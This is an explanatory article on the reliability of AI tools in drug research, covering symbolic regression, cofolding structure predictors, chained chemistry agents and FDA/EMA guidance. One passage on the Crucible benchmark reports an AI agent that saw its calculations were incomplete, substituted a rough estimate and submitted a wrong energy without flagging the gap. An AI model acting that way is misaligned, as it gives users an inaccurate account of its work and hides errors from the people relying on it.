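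Saveliev and colleagues then applied IGSR to RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies most human genes into RNA. The enzyme pauses often as it moves along the DNA, and biologists don't fully understand why. The data covered more than 250 features of each site, such as the nearby DNA letters and the proteins the DNA winds around. The researchers used these features to predict a pause score between 0 and 1, the share of the signal in a 200-letter window that comes from the pause site itself.

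The researchers' choice of data affected the signs in the equation. When the data mixed pause sites with ordinary ones, the term for tightly packed DNA had a weight of +0.018. When they used only pause sites and asked how strong each pause was, a term of the same form had a weight of −0.017. Both can be right, since a feature may make pauses more common but weaker. But someone who read only one equation could easily draw too general a conclusion.

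For a third equation they added a map of DNA methylation, the small chemical tags that cells attach to DNA. With s as the methylation signal, IGSR returned two terms for it:

0.0878·s − 0.2199·ln(1 + s)

One weight is positive and the other negative, so the effect depends on their sum. At s = 1 the sum is about −0.065, which means methylated sites have weaker pauses. From this, the team hypothesized that methylation within genes suppresses pausing. Biologists already knew that methylation at the start of a gene can keep the enzyme from starting, but reports conflicted on its effect further along the gene.

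To test the hypothesis, the team treated human colon-cancer cells for three days with 5-azacytidine, a drug that removes methylation from DNA, then let them recover for two days. Control cells received only the solvent. If methylation suppresses pausing, removing it should increase pausing. Pauses did become more frequent and stronger in two separate repeats of the experiment, with about 3,000 pause sites in each condition.

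This is much better evidence than a low error on held-out data. In the original records, methylation and pausing might have been correlated because both depend on how active a gene is. Here the researchers changed methylation themselves, so that explanation can't account for the difference between treated and untreated cells.

However, cells also build the drug into their RNA, and it can damage DNA, so pausing may have increased for a reason unrelated to methylation. Removing the methylation tags from a few chosen genes and comparing them with untouched genes in the same cells would test the role of methylation more directly. The p-values are below 10⁻³², but they come from comparing thousands of sites in cells from only a few dishes, so they are weak evidence that another laboratory or another type of cell would give the same result.

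The experiment also tested only the direction of the effect. A wrong hypothesis would have had a fair chance of getting that right, and any equation with a negative methylation effect would have passed. Only seven of ten IGSR runs on the original data supported the hypothesis, as did six of ten on an independent set of measurements. The team therefore treats the equation as an approximation that suggests experiments and does not claim that it describes the mechanism.

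That caution fits IGSR's record on problems with known answers. On the *LLM-SRBench* problems with invented terms, its median error was less than a millionth of the variation in the data, yet it found the right form of equation only about 6% of the time. Saveliev and colleagues warn of equations that are "mathematically elegant and statistically accurate on limited data, yet scientifically spurious". They want such equations reviewed by experts and tested in experiments before anyone bases a medical or policy decision on them.

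### Structure predictors and altered binding sites

Drug developers also rely on models that give no equation. Most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, called the binding site. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape together with the position of the drug or other small molecule, called the ligand. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier program. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* points out that an error can send a project after the wrong molecule, wasting time and money.

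Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such programs base their predictions on the forces between atoms. The protein CDK2 binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and they altered the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. They then gave the altered protein to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. For comparison, they ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in the binding pocket.

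| Change to the binding site | ATP in the pocket, by simulation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four roughly correct |
| All 11 replaced with glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All four kept ATP in much the same position |
| All 11 replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | All four still favoured the pocket, and two left ATP entirely inside |
| Each replaced with an amino acid of opposite character | 0% | ATP stayed in the pocket |

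The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP also stayed in the pocket 42% of the time in the simulation. The results for the other two changes are harder to defend. Some of the predicted structures also had overlapping atoms, which makes them physically implausible.

CDK2 was in the programs' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a protein that wasn't. Three of the four programs placed its ligand correctly, and kept placing it there however the team altered the pocket. The team then tested AlphaFold 3 on altered versions of 285 protein–ligand pairs. After each kind of change, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. The program's confidence score was little help in telling which predictions were wrong.

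The likely reason is that these programs look up related proteins and use them as a guide. CDK2 has about 300 amino acids, and a version with 11 changes still matches the same related proteins, so the program receives nearly the same input. A single change in a binding site can make a tumour resistant to a drug, and a program that fails to detect 11 changes may well miss that one too, which could mislead its users.

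Changing the ligand gave a more mixed result. When Masters and colleagues attached methyl groups to glucose, which weakens its binding to an enzyme, Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first group. They count this as the expected response, but in their own simulation, glucose with one added methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time and mostly came loose only after the second. Chai-1 may have responded too early, while the other models responded too late.

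Other work supports the view that the programs rely on familiar examples. According to Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, accuracy falls almost linearly as test cases become less similar to the training data. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* examined Boltz-2, a newer program that also predicts how strongly a ligand binds. Boltz-2 rivalled a computationally demanding physical simulation on one protein but did worse than ordinary docking software on another. It tended to do well where the correct ligands resembled known compounds in a database used to train it. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) adds that predictions get worse for longer proteins, although the same physics applies to them.

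A flawed predicted structure can still help researchers find drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* notes that AlphaFold 2's structures did worse than experimental ones in tests on known ligands, yet led researchers to about as many new ligands, of similar quality. In early screening, researchers test every promising molecule in the laboratory anyway, so a wrong prediction wastes some work. The danger is greater when the predicted structure is itself the evidence for a claim, such as that a drug will still bind to a mutated protein.

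Masters and colleagues recommend starting with quick checks, such as counting overlapping atoms and repeating the prediction with slightly different inputs. Simulations or experiments should follow before anyone relies on the result for an important decision. In the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, Lill says it would be even better to build physical laws into future models as prior constraints.

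### A small error in a chain of steps

AI agents now connect such tools to one another, so one tool's mistake becomes the next tool's input. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, describes a chemistry agent doing a routine check on whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and kept going. Mukherjee asks what happens when the next decision is based on a wrong answer.

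*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the long chains of steps that an agent can run. An agent may convert a molecule from a line of text into a three-dimensional file, prepare that file for a docking program, run a simulation and summarise the result. If the conversion drops the mark that distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image, every later calculation may run without error on the wrong molecule. If each of 20 steps had a 2% chance of an unnoticed error, about a third of runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

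Some agents notice a problem but submit an answer anyway. In *Crucible* (2026), a set of chemistry tasks for AI agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to calculate the energy difference between two shapes of a molecule. The software rejected four of the agent's eight planned calculations. The agent recognised that the remaining results were not enough, filled the gap with a rough estimate and submitted 4.5 kilocalories per mole, twice the correct value.

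An error of that size grows when a later step uses it. At body temperature, the correct energy makes the less stable shape roughly 40 times rarer than the other, while the agent's figure makes it about 1,500 times rarer. If the rare shape is the one that fits the protein, the next program could reject a useful drug. In another *Crucible* task, an agent ranked candidates for the identity of an unknown compound. A tool had flagged the molecular formula of one candidate, but the agent still ranked it first and put the candidate with the correct formula second.

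A check between steps could have stopped both errors. *Molecular LLM Agents* recommends testing whether the molecule is still the same after each conversion, and whether the agent can recover from a failed calculation or ask a person for help. Errors are hard to detect from the final answer alone because a wrong energy looks much like a right one.

### Anthropic's repeat pattern

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new molecular biology laboratory had made its first discovery. Claude agents there read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test the agents' reports by experiment. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) reports that after 21 hours, a system of 950 agents had found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern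 before and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

Some biologists objected angrily. One argued in a widely shared post, endorsed by the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding strange genes next to repeats is often the easy part. Critics also pointed to earlier research and accused the company behind the disputed claim of exaggerating. MIT Technology Review acknowledges that narrowing down millions of sequences is valuable but calls for a clearer standard for what counts as a discovery.

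The announcement contains several claims that need different checks. A short program can confirm that the repeats are there. Establishing that they are new requires a literature search by people who know the field, and the A-Lab's claim to dozens of new materials failed at this step. Experiments, such as deleting the repeats and seeing whether the enzyme still works, can test what they do. The comparison with CRISPR is a stronger claim than any of these, because CRISPR became important only after years of work on what its repeats were for and how to use them. Kosmos, too, was least reliable when interpreting results.

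### The US drug regulator's framework

A company that wants a drug approved has to convince a regulator, whatever scientists think of its model. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA guidance isn't legally binding on companies, even in final form. The draft doesn't cover the use of AI in drug discovery, so it wouldn't apply to IGSR's methylation hypothesis or to a predicted structure used only to choose molecules for testing.

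The framework resembles the V&V 40 standard. The company states the question the model will help answer and the context of use, which is exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will be used with it. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. Next it plans the tests, runs them, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

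One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the pneumonia case. A company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction, and it wants to use a model to identify participants who can safely go home after taking it instead of being monitored in hospital for a day. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high and the company needs strong evidence.

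The same approach works for a discovered dosing equation. Imagine a blood thinner that is safe and effective at between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre of blood. From the records of 32 adults, a program finds that the body clears 0.05 litres of blood of the drug per hour for each kilogram of body weight W. To hold the level at 2 milligrams per litre, the daily dose in milligrams is then

24 × 2 × 0.05·W = 2.4·W

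or 168 milligrams for someone who weighs 70 kilograms.

| Part of the framework | Dosing equation |
|---|---|
| Question | What starting dose keeps the level between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre? |
| Context of use | Adults of 50 to 100 kilograms with healthy kidneys; a doctor measures the level on the third day and adjusts the dose |
| Risk | Moderate influence, because the blood test can correct the dose; severe consequences, because too much of the drug causes bleeding |
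| Evidence | Measured levels in new patients, including some from other hospitals, with the largest acceptable error set in advance |

The restriction to healthy kidneys matters because weak kidneys might clear the drug at half the normal rate, and the level would then reach 4 milligrams per litre. If one patient in 20 has weak kidneys, there is a 19% chance that the 32 records include no such patient, and a 77% chance that a test on five held-out patients includes none. A test would need 59 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

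Real datasets can be this small. Saveliev and colleagues tested IGSR on measurements of warfarin, a common blood thinner, from 32 patients who each took a single dose. The data included their weight, age and sex, but not the gene variants that strongly affect how fast people clear warfarin, so no equation could include those variants.

The doses in the data matter as much as the patients. In the simulated lung-cancer problem, radiotherapy kills tumour cells at a rate of

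0.0398·d + 0.00398·d²

where d is the day's dose in grays, the unit of absorbed radiation. None of IGSR's 25 runs found the squared term. Saveliev and colleagues explain that it was too small to matter at the doses they simulated, but there is a further reason. The simulated patients received either 2 grays or nothing on a given day, so d² was always equal to 2d, and the linear term could absorb the squared one completely. Its weight would then be 0.0398 + 2 × 0.00398 = 0.0478, which is the weight in one of their example fits. At 2 grays the shorter formula is exact. At 10 grays it gives 0.48 instead of 0.80, so a doctor who used it to plan larger doses would underestimate their effect by 40%.

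The asthma problem can also recur in hospital records. If doctors already give frail patients smaller doses of the blood thinner, those patients may bleed less often than others. If the data omit the dose, a program could produce an equation in which frailty protects against bleeding, and doses based on that equation would be higher for the patients least able to tolerate the drug. A trial that assigns doses at random within a safe range would remove this confounder.

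If the evidence is insufficient, the FDA's draft lets the company collect more data, change the model or add safeguards. The company can also reduce the model's influence, for example by moving the blood test to the first day, or limit the equation to patients for whom the evidence is good.

### The European counterpart

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted a reflection paper on AI in September 2024. It also ties the amount of evidence to the risk, which it divides into risk to patients and impact on the regulator's decision. Unlike the FDA's draft, it discusses drug discovery. The EMA considers the risk there generally low, but expects developers to check the data and models if the results become part of the evidence for a medicine.

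The paper treats AI that sets doses for individual patients as high-risk, and calls for guidance that doctors can assess critically and a fallback treatment plan in case the system fails. A formula as short as 2.4·W is easier to assess because a doctor can work out the dose by hand and notice when it looks wrong. The EMA expects developers to freeze the model before a late-stage trial so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

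In January 2026 the two agencies published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, including a clear context of use and checks in proportion to the risk. If a company builds the dosing equation into software that advises doctors, medical device rules may also apply, and the AI Act's requirements for human oversight may apply in the European Union.
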